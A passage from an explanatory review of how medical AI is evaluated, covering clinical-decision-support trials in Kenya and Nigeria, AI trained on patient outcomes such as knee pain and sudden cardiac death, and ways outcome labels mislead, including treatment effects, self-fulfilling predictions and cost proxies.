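| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment | 17% | 24% |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition who were diagnosed with it | 38% | 36% |

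None of these differences is clear, and some of the groups were small. But if the AI had improved diagnosis and treatment as much as the ratings suggest, we might expect at least one of these measures to have improved noticeably. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost, so prescribing may have changed a little. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, which makes it less reliable.

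The AI probably improved some decisions, but by less than the ratings suggested, because raters also gave higher scores to fuller notes. The trial was probably too small and too short to detect this smaller improvement. To measure how much the ratings overstate the improvement, researchers need a judge who has seen the patient as well as the record.

### Three judges of the same care plans

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then read the AI's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced. The study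 can show whether different judges of the same plans agree, but not whether the AI helped patients, since it never affected their treatment.

The health workers liked the AI. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found at least one error in about 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With AI, slightly fewer plans left out a necessary drug, but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

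Three academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano also judged the plans for 59 of the patients, two of them rating each patient. They had the written notes and test results but had not met the patients. The table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 people:

| Change with AI, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
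|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 (unclear) |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 (unclear) |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 (unclear) |
| Plans judged less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 | −7.1 (unclear) |

The academics clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. The two groups differed less on long-term harm, where their estimates were similar but the on-site physicians' estimate was less precise. Abaluck and colleagues selected the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of judge can disagree, but not how often they would disagree about ordinary patients.

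Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academics gave them more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training, so they may have better understood the long-term risks. Or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that treatment would work or that the patients wanted it.

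A third possibility is that the clinics had different priorities. The researchers' instructions to the AI included guidelines for these clinics that described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. An on-site physician who shared that view would see little value in a plan to address high blood pressure. Much of this disagreement is factual, and researchers could settle that part by following similar patients to see whether starting treatment at such a visit prevents strokes.

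### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory tests provided a third judge, one that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. They could then check whether each plan would have tested the right people. The table counts patients without relevant symptoms as negative:

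| | Positive cases | Positive cases the plan would have tested: before AI → after AI | Negative cases the plan would have tested: before AI → after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 → 12 | 300 → 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 → 3 | 25 → 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 → 5 | 37 → 60 |

Across the three conditions, the health workers would have tested for 19 of the 79 positive cases under their original plans and 20 after seeing the AI's comments. The AI spared some people an unnecessary malaria test but led health workers to order many more tests for the other two conditions in patients who tested negative. The tests cost little, so even one extra case might be worth finding, but the improvement is smaller than the academics' ratings would suggest. The AI also did not clearly make patients' treatment more likely to match their test results.

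These results also cast doubt on the on-site physicians as judges. Under their plans, the physicians would have tested only 16 of the 79 positive cases, fewer than the health workers would have, although they would also have tested fewer than half as many negative cases. A physician who examines the patient has more information than one who reads the notes, but agreement with that physician, as with any other expert, cannot show that a model is better than the expert.

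The laboratory tests come closest to an impartial standard, but they covered only three conditions and were done during the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. They provide no evidence about the patients with high blood pressure, over whom the two groups of physicians disagreed most.

Abaluck and colleagues also looked at why the AI's comments had so little effect. The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. They used another language model to classify the recommendations, and found that 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. In one case, the AI told a health worker to treat for malaria only if a test was positive. The health worker removed the test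 from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Some of those recommendations may have been right, because the physicians missed many positive cases.

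### What a newer model might change

All three studies tested AI that is now old. The 2025 Kenyan study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), and the trial used one from May 2025. The Nigerian patients visited their clinics between January and May 2025. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and say readers should not take their results as a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

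OpenAI, which funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis, argues that the model's performance is "no longer the limiting factor". The trial partly supports this, since the panel approved of most of the advice in red alerts and clinicians often didn't follow it. But a review of alerts can't find problems that the AI didn't flag. In the 2025 study, three safety reports concerned errors that the AI had not corrected, including a drug that a woman should not have taken in early pregnancy. The Nigerian results also suggest that better advice would have helped, at least with the model and instructions used there.

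A newer model might therefore catch more errors and give health workers less bad advice to sort through, but it would still lack any symptoms that nobody had recorded. Treatment failures would also still be rare among people with coughs and colds, so repeating the Kenyan trial with a better model and the same number of patients could easily produce another unclear result. Researchers would learn more from studying patients at higher risk, like those in the Taiwanese trial of alerts for risk of death.

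## AI trained and tested on what happened to the patient

In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, researchers had to find someone to judge advice that an AI had already given. Developers can also use outcomes earlier, by training an AI to predict what happens to patients instead of what experts say about them. An *outcome-anchored label* is a training or test label based on what happened to the person, not on an expert's reading. For the 55-year-old woman's mammogram, the label would be whether doctors diagnosed breast cancer within three years, rather than the radiologist's "no cancer".

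### How the method works

Researchers choose a fact about the patient that the expert's reading is supposed to indicate but that doesn't depend on that reading, such as a later death or the patient's own account of her pain. They train a model to predict this fact from an image or heart trace. Then, in patients left out of the training, they compare how well the fact is predicted by the model and by the expert's reading or the rule doctors normally follow.

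An AI trained and tested on what happened to the patient can score higher than the expert, because the expert's judgments are also checked against the outcome. Suppose a radiologist clears 1,000 women and an AI flags 50 of them. Measured against the radiologist's labels, all 50 flags are mistakes. But if 10 of those 50 women develop cancer within three years, compared with 5 of the other 950, the flagged women had 38 times the risk of the others. Recorded outcomes can also be wrong or incomplete, but their errors are usually different from the radiologist's.

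### Knee pain

Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The scale dates from 1957, and according to Obermeyer's *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire and did not mention their race or sex. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, such as stress or poor access to treatment, or the grade might miss something inside it. An AI trained to reproduce radiologists' grades couldn't help decide between these explanations, because it would learn to miss whatever the grades miss.

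In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained an AI on patients' own pain scores. Their data had 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one time, from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall. Their pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale.

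The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, so it did not do without experts entirely. To see how much of the racial gap each measure of severity could account for, the researchers used a model of this form:

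pain score = constant + *a* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + *b* × severity

Here *a* is the gap that remains between Black patients and others whose knees are equally severe. Obermeyer gives the share of the gap that each measure removed, and the last column applies it to a gap of 10.6 points:

| Measure of severity | Share of the gap removed | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 points |
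| Radiologists' grade | 9% | About 9.6 points |
| AI trained on pain | 43% | About 6.0 points |

The AI accounted for 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grade did, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8. It also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the gap in pain by income and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

This is good evidence that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, went further in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), saying that "the pain is in the knee". But more than half of the gap remained, and a network can predict pain without detecting its cause. If it inferred from an X-ray that a patient was Black or overweight, it could predict worse pain and shrink the gap without detecting any joint damage. One check is whether its scores distinguish more painful knees from less painful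 ones among Black patients alone.

The comparison is also weak evidence of radiologists' skill. The grade has only five levels and is meant to describe arthritis, not to predict pain. A radiologist could apply it perfectly, and the resulting grades could still predict pain less accurately than a network trained on pain scores.

The study shows even less about surgery. Doctors consider the X-ray grade when they decide who should have a knee replacement. In a simulation, Obermeyer and his colleagues used the AI's score instead of the grade to decide which patients with severe pain were eligible, which doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the algorithm as a new kind of tool because its developers built it specifically to remedy a health disparity. It would do so only if knee replacement relieves these patients'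 pain.

The newly eligible patients would have knees that look fairly healthy to a radiologist, so the results of surgery in patients with worse grades may not apply to them. If their pain comes from something that a new joint doesn't fix, they would face the risks of major surgery without getting relief. Researchers could test whether surgery helps by randomising patients with severe pain, a mild grade and a high AI score to surgery or other treatment, and asking about their pain a year later.

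Outcomes are also useful for testing an AI that grades X-rays as experts do. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* used X-rays of 359 people aged 71 to 80 in Hertfordshire, England, which both clinicians and software graded on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The researchers measured how well the grades predicted pain and poor function, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' grades had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.70, and the software's grades predicted about as well among women. We should expect roughly this result from software that gives the same kind of grade as a clinician, however closely the two agree.

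### Tests for heart attacks

Every patient in the knee study had a pain score, but doctors in an emergency department find out whether a patient has a blocked heart artery only if they order a test. Their decisions not to test therefore can't be checked directly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, worked around this by using two different outcomes.

They trained a model to predict, from what the hospital knew about a patient, whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage, such as a stent or bypass surgery. The share of tests that lead to such treatment is called the yield. They then looked at patients for whom the doctors' decisions did not fit the predicted risk:

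- Some patients had a test although the model rated their risk as low. If the doctors had noticed a warning sign that the model couldn't see, these tests should have had a good yield. They rarely found anything to treat.
- Other patients had no test although the model rated their risk as high. If the doctors had good reason to be reassured, these patients should have stayed well. Many went on to have serious heart problems or die.

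An evaluator who scored the model by its agreement with doctors' decisions would have counted both groups as the model's mistakes. Judged by outcomes, the doctors often appear to have been wrong instead, testing some patients who didn't need it and failing to test others who did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that financial incentives can't easily explain this, since a hospital that profits from tests has no reason to withhold them from the patients most likely to need them. They suggest that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a hospital that cut testing for all patients would lose useful tests along with needless ones.

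A heart attack in an untested patient doesn't prove that a test would have prevented it. The study therefore compared emergency shifts that order more tests with shifts that order fewer, since patients have little control over which shift they meet. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift that tested more, but low-risk patients did not. This is much stronger evidence than prediction alone, although those shifts may also differ in other aspects of care.

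### Predicting sudden cardiac death

A dangerous heart rhythm can stop the heart pumping and kill within minutes. An implanted defibrillator can detect such a rhythm and end it with a shock, but it is hard to know who needs one. Doctors rely mainly on a low ejection fraction, the sign of a weak heart that the American and Taiwanese ECG alerts looked for. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, that many people who die suddenly had a normal ejection fraction or had never had it measured, and that most defibrillators implanted because of a low ejection fraction never fire.

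In June 2026, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues published *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* in *Nature*. They linked 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region to death certificates and health records, and trained a neural network to predict sudden cardiac death without needing cardiologists to say which ECGs looked dangerous. They excluded ECGs from patients who already had a defibrillator, because the device might have prevented the deaths that the network was learning to predict.

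Researchers who keep adjusting a model while checking it against the same test data can end up fitting it to quirks of those data. To guard against this, the team opened only 60% of the data during development, according to the study's *Peer Review File*. They planned to retrain the model on that 60%, make no further changes, and then repeat the main analysis on the remaining 40%.

Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the final results, which come from 119,541 held-back ECGs recorded from 35,885 patients under 80. The model's AUC was 0.872. The researchers compared its high-risk group with patients who had a reduced ejection fraction:

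| | High risk according to the AI | Reduced ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year | 7.0% | 4.6% |

For every 10,000 ECGs, the AI would flag 220, and sudden death would follow about 15 of those within a year. Using a reduced ejection fraction instead would flag 190, with sudden death following about 9. The AI is clearly better at picking out people at risk. But in the development data, sudden death followed about 52 of every 10,000 ECGs, and if the rate was similar in the held-back data, the AI's high-risk group included only about three in ten of the deaths.

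Of the patients the AI flagged, 86.1% did not have a known reduced ejection fraction. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) presents this as a sign that the ejection fraction is an inadequate marker. That is only partly fair, because patients who were never tested can't have a known reduced ejection fraction, and about 78% of the ECGs in the development data came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction. A better comparison uses only patients whose ejection fraction was measured and normal. Among them, the AI identified a group with a 6.4% annual rate of sudden death, higher than the 4.6% among patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

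The researchers told the referees, however, that adding the ejection fraction improved on predictions from the ECG alone, so doctors would probably do best to use both.

### Checks in the United States and Taiwan

The researchers also tested the model in two other countries, where they had to use different outcomes:

| | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death, from death certificates | 0.872 |
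| United States | Dangerous heart rhythms, from medical records | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrests caused by heart rhythm, from a hospital registry | 0.767 |

In the American data, dangerous rhythms followed 29.1% of the riskiest ECGs (the top 2.2%) within a year, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs.

One referee called these checks "forced" and suggested moving them to a supplement or dropping them. Some dangerous rhythms stop on their own, so counting them is not the same as counting deaths. The Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency department, and the researchers chose how many with and without a cardiac arrest to include, so those data can't show how common arrests are among the people the AI flags.

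The researchers accepted these limits but kept the checks in the paper. They replied that no measure of sudden cardiac death is perfect, and that different specialists trust different ones. This is a good answer, because a network that had merely learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates should not be able to predict heart rhythms in American records. The Taiwanese data also helped test what the model was predicting. In the version of the paper that the referees read, the model did only slightly better than guessing on cardiac arrests that a heart rhythm had *not* caused. This matters because a defibrillator can't prevent those arrests.

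Another referee asked how a new hospital would decide which patients counted as high risk. The researchers had chosen the Swedish threshold from rates of sudden death in the comparison arms of defibrillator trials. In response, they applied the same level of predicted risk elsewhere. Before the model's final training, this threshold flagged about 2% of ECGs in Sweden but 23% in the United States, where the patients were much sicker. Few hospitals could follow up nearly a quarter of their ECG patients, so many would need a higher threshold.

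The researchers had not released the trained model, so other teams could not repeat the analysis in full. They told the referees they would have preferred to release it but were unsure how European privacy law applied.

### What the AI had noticed

To find out what the network was responding to, the team built a second network that could draw ECGs. It altered a real low-risk trace step by step so that the first network rated the trace as more and more dangerous. Cardiologists already associate many of the changes with risk, but one was new. In aVL, one of the 12 views of the heart that a standard ECG records, the end of the main upward spike became slurred, and the sharp dip that normally follows it was missing.

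A referee was surprised that a single view mattered so much. The researchers repeated the procedure, and aVL consistently showed the most visible change. But when they trained 12 separate models, each on one view, each predicted sudden death nearly as well overall as the full model, though they were worse at identifying the people at highest risk. The information is therefore spread across the whole ECG, though people can see it most easily in one view. Another referee asked whether the slurring was just a sign of a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The researchers' analysis suggests that the slurring adds about as much information as the usual measure of that fault already provides.

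A simple measurement of the slurring had an AUC of only about 0.6, so a cardiologist who learned to spot it could not replace the model. The slurring is mainly useful as a clue to the disease. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring, which could cause the slurring by disrupting electrical signals. Obermeyer told Scientific American that this link is preliminary and that no one has confirmed it with biopsies.

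### Would defibrillators help the people it flags?

The researchers also estimated whether defibrillators helped high-risk patients who already had one. They couldn't simply compare patients with and without the device, because doctors choose who gets it. Instead, they asked whether high-risk patients with defibrillators died less often than we would expect from their high risk and their defibrillators considered separately. With invented death rates, the calculation works like this:

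| | No defibrillator | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk ECG | 2% | 3% |
| High-risk ECG | 20% | 10% |

In this example, low-risk patients with a defibrillator die one percentage point more often than those without one, presumably because doctors gave the device to sicker people. If the same difference applied to high-risk patients, 21% of those with a defibrillator would die. Only 10% do, about half the expected figure. In the real data, high-risk patients with defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected, Patient Care Online reports.

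The calculation assumes that doctors' choices add the same amount of risk in both rows. One referee warned that unmeasured differences between patients could distort the result, and the researchers added a clearer caution. Another noticed an oddity in the underlying figures, where defibrillators seemed to go with more sudden deaths but fewer deaths overall. The researchers explained that doctors give defibrillators to people they think may die suddenly, based on signs that the ECG model doesn't capture. This explanation is plausible and satisfied the referee, but it also confirms that patients with defibrillators differ from other patients in ways the model doesn't capture.

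When the researchers applied the same method to patients with a reduced ejection fraction, they got a result close to that of randomised trials, which supports the estimate. But this check is least informative about the patients whom only the AI would flag. The estimate itself may also provide little information about them, because doctors usually choose patients for defibrillators by their ejection fraction. Many of the high-risk patients who had a defibrillator therefore probably had a reduced ejection fraction and would have qualified without the AI.

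A trial of older ECG markers shows why this matters. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) describes REFINE-ICD, which tested nearly 2,000 people who had survived a heart attack. Those with two abnormal markers died at 2.6 times the rate of those without them, so the markers predicted death well. The researchers then randomised 597 people who had both markers and a moderately reduced ejection fraction to receive a defibrillator or not:

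| After about 5.7 years | Defibrillator | No defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 24.5% | 21.3% |
| Sudden cardiac death | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Defibrillators did not reduce deaths overall, and the small difference in sudden deaths could easily be due to chance. The markers identified people who were likely to die, but mostly from causes a defibrillator can't treat. Even if the device had prevented every sudden death, overall mortality would have fallen by less than four percentage points.

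The new model has a better chance of success because its high-risk group had more sudden deaths in one year than the REFINE-ICD comparison group had in nearly six. But a model that predicts an outcome better than experts do can improve it only if there is a treatment that works for the people it identifies, and doctors use that treatment. The alert in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* also came from a model that predicted deaths, and the evidence that the alert saved lives came from randomising patients, not from the accuracy of the model's predictions.

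Obermeyer told Scientific American that doctors could use the AI's result to choose people for further tests. He does not recommend implanting a defibrillator based on that result alone. Further testing should help patients who turn out to have an undiscovered low ejection fraction. The decision is harder for patients whose ejection fraction is normal, because doctors following the usual rule would send them home even though the AI would still estimate their risk at about 6% a year. HCPLive reports that in the next phase of the research, clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The patches may reveal dangerous rhythms and help explain the new pattern, but they won't show whether treating these patients saves lives.

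Patient Care Online reports that the researchers call for randomised trials, and the model could make one feasible. If defibrillators halved the rate of sudden death in the flagged group, from 7% to 3.5% a year, a one-year trial would need about 640 people in each arm by the standard formula. Researchers could find the participants by running the AI on ECGs from about 58,000 people. A trial that counted deaths from all causes would have to be larger, but it would also include any deaths caused by the implants.

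## When a recorded outcome is a misleading label

The developers of the sudden-death model had to leave out patients with defibrillators because their treatment could have changed the outcome. Most medical records have a similar limitation, since they show what happened under the treatment doctors chose but not what would have happened under a different one. An outcome-anchored label can therefore be accurate and still mislead an AI trained on it.

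### Treatment can hide risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how this went wrong when one program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

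In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which more than offset the added risk. A hospital that treated these patients as low-risk and sent them home would have taken away the treatment that was saving them.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. The researchers assumed that it had also learned the asthma rule, and they couldn't see what similar rules it contained. They decided to proceed only with models they could read and correct, such as logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Testing the network on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A model that gave them their true, higher risk would have scored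 worse, just as an AI that corrects an expert's mistake scores worse when graded against the expert's label.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that in pneumonia records from the late 1980s, patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds. In all three sets of intensive-care records they studied, which together span three decades at one hospital, patients with dangerously high blood sodium were less likely to die than patients with slightly raised sodium, probably because doctors treated the extreme cases more aggressively. A similar pattern for creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, grew stronger over time. Better treatment can therefore make outcome labels more misleading, although Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that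 prospective studies are needed to confirm that treatment is the cause.

In a 2022 talk, Caruana argued that the uncorrected pneumonia model is right for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, which the records show. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk of sending that person home, which the records don't show because they covered only people in hospital.

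### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A model can also help to cause the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that doctors treat 200 patients with a serious illness, and that 40 of the 100 patients in group A die, along with 30 of the 100 in group B. A model trained on these records gives everyone in group A a 40% risk of death and everyone in group B a 30% risk. The treatment is unpleasant and scarce, so doctors stop giving it to group A, whose prospects look worse. Without treatment, 60 of them die:

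| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld from group A |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Deaths in group B | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All deaths | 70 | 90 |
| The model's AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

To calculate the AUC, we pair each patient who died with each survivor and find the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half. When everyone was treated, there were 70 deaths and 130 survivors, which makes 9,100 pairs. In 2,800 of these (40 × 70), the person who died was in group A and the survivor was in group B, so the model ranked them correctly. Another 4,500 pairs were ties because both patients were in the same group. The AUC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250) ÷ 9,100, or 0.55. The 20 additional deaths after the change raise it to (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900, or 0.65, which makes the model seem more accurate.

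In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. They considered a simple case with two groups of patients whose relative sizes stay the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now they treat only the group with the better predicted outcome. If the treatment never makes either group worse, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise. The change also harms patients if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that loses it. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was to begin with.

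The opposite can happen when doctors use a model to find the patients who most need help. Suppose that without treatment, 60 patients in group A and 30 in group B would die. If doctors treated group A and cut its deaths to 40, the model's AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.55. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that had helped doctors save 20 lives.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. In the first example, 60% of group A die instead of the predicted 40%, so this check would show that something had changed. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model on the new records, it would make things worse. The updated model would predict a 60% risk for group A, which would match the new death rate exactly and give doctors even more reason to withhold treatment. Good calibration also doesn't show that a model is beneficial.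 Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

In real hospitals, doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and they don't always follow a model's threshold. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without unusual treatment effects. The danger is therefore realistic, but the simulations don't show how often it occurs.

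### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors' own predictions can come true in the same way. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, such withdrawal is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction, and a model trained on the records may learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support instead of which patients could recover.

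Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients from one centre. Nobody could know whether 1,431 of them would have recovered, because they died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when treatment may have been limited. The researchers asked 38 specialists to review these cases, usually three or four to a case, and estimate the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if treatment had continued.

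In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. Labelling all these patients as hopeless would therefore be a mistake, but in 86% of cases every specialist put the chance below 10%. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Results from another hospital are more reassuring about doctors' predictions. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports that some patients there stayed on life support despite poor test results, and none made an unexpected late recovery. However, that hospital observed most patients for at least seven days before deciding about life support. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, half the withdrawals based on expected brain damage happened within 76 hours, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took longer than 91 hours to wake.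 Both results could be right if waiting longer makes the predictions more reliable.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the specialists' estimates to compare prediction models. Models with similar AUCs among patients whose outcomes were known could give very different estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Making the researchers' own model agree more closely with the specialists generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Nobody can say which model is right about the patients who died, so for them evaluators must again compare an AI with expert opinion.

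### Cost in place of illness

A label can also record the wrong outcome. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The developers used cost to stand in for illness because sicker people usually need more care.

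The product predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because about $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Correcting the difference would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

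To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models on the same data to predict different outcomes. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
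| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An evaluator who cared only about predicting cost would have chosen the first model, which selected the fewest Black patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84%.

The number of recorded conditions isn't a perfect measure of illness either, because a doctor has to diagnose them, and people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated the risk in every racial group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which confirmed that Black patients with the same score were sicker.

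Treatment can also distort a proxy. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the cost data and found that cost misclassified patients' needs at different rates inside and outside the programme. Closer supervision in the programme may have led to more care, and so higher costs, for patients who were no sicker than those outside it.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared a model that used all the available information with one that used only current health, and concluded that leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and fairness when developers have only a proxy label. Past spending, for example, helps a model predict future spending partly because it reveals who has had trouble getting care.

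### Noise, mixed causes and chance

Even the right outcome can be hard to record accurately. A doctor signing a death certificate may have to guess why someone died at home, and two people with equally painful knees may give different pain scores. If such errors are unrelated to anything the AI or the expert uses, they tend to pull both AUCs towards 0.5 without favouring either. They are more dangerous when they follow a pattern a model can learn, such as a local habit in filling in death certificates.

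An outcome may also have several causes, and the decision under study may be only a small one. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 South Korean stroke patients to test an AI that chose drugs to prevent another stroke. One analysis scored patients mainly on their disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. On this score, the AI's choices appeared better than the doctors' (P = 0.0002).

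But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how bad the stroke was. Information from before treatment explained 70% of the variation in disability. When Rhee subtracted the results this information predicted, the AI's apparent advantage fell by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction could have removed some real benefit too, but Rhee estimates this was at most 27%, too little to explain the fall. The analysis covers a single registry, so other researchers would need to repeat it elsewhere.

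Chance limits how well any model can predict outcomes. If everyone in group A had a 40% risk of death and everyone in group B a 30% risk, a model that gave every patient's exact risk would still have an AUC of only 0.55.

A good decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%. On average, 10 of every 100 patients who take it will still die, and 80 of every 100 who don't will live. If each decision were judged by its own outcome, taking the drug would look like a mistake for the 10 who died, and going without it would look right for the 80 who lived. Patients should take the drug, but only the difference in death rates between the two groups shows this.

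### The average outcome if patients followed the AI

Evaluators should therefore ask how patients would do on average if they all received what the AI advised. In symbols, this is:

*V*(π) = E[*Y*(π(*X*))]

*X* is the information the AI has about a patient, and the policy π is the rule that turns it into advice. *Y*(π(*X*)) is the outcome the patient would have after following the advice, and E is the average over all patients. If *Y* is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, treating everyone in the earlier example has a value of 65% (130 survivors out of 200). Withholding treatment from group A has a value of 55%, even though the model's AUC is higher.

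Records don't show this value directly, because some patients received a different treatment from the one the AI would have advised. A common solution is inverse probability weighting, which *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Researchers keep the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's advice, and give more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for patients like them:

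estimated value = total of (outcome ÷ chance of receiving that treatment) for the matching patients ÷ number of all patients

Take a new example with 100 sicker and 100 healthier patients. The AI advises treating the sicker group and not the healthier one, but doctors treated only 20 patients in each group:

| | Sicker group | Healthier group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice | Treat | Don't treat | |
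| Patients whose care matched the advice | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
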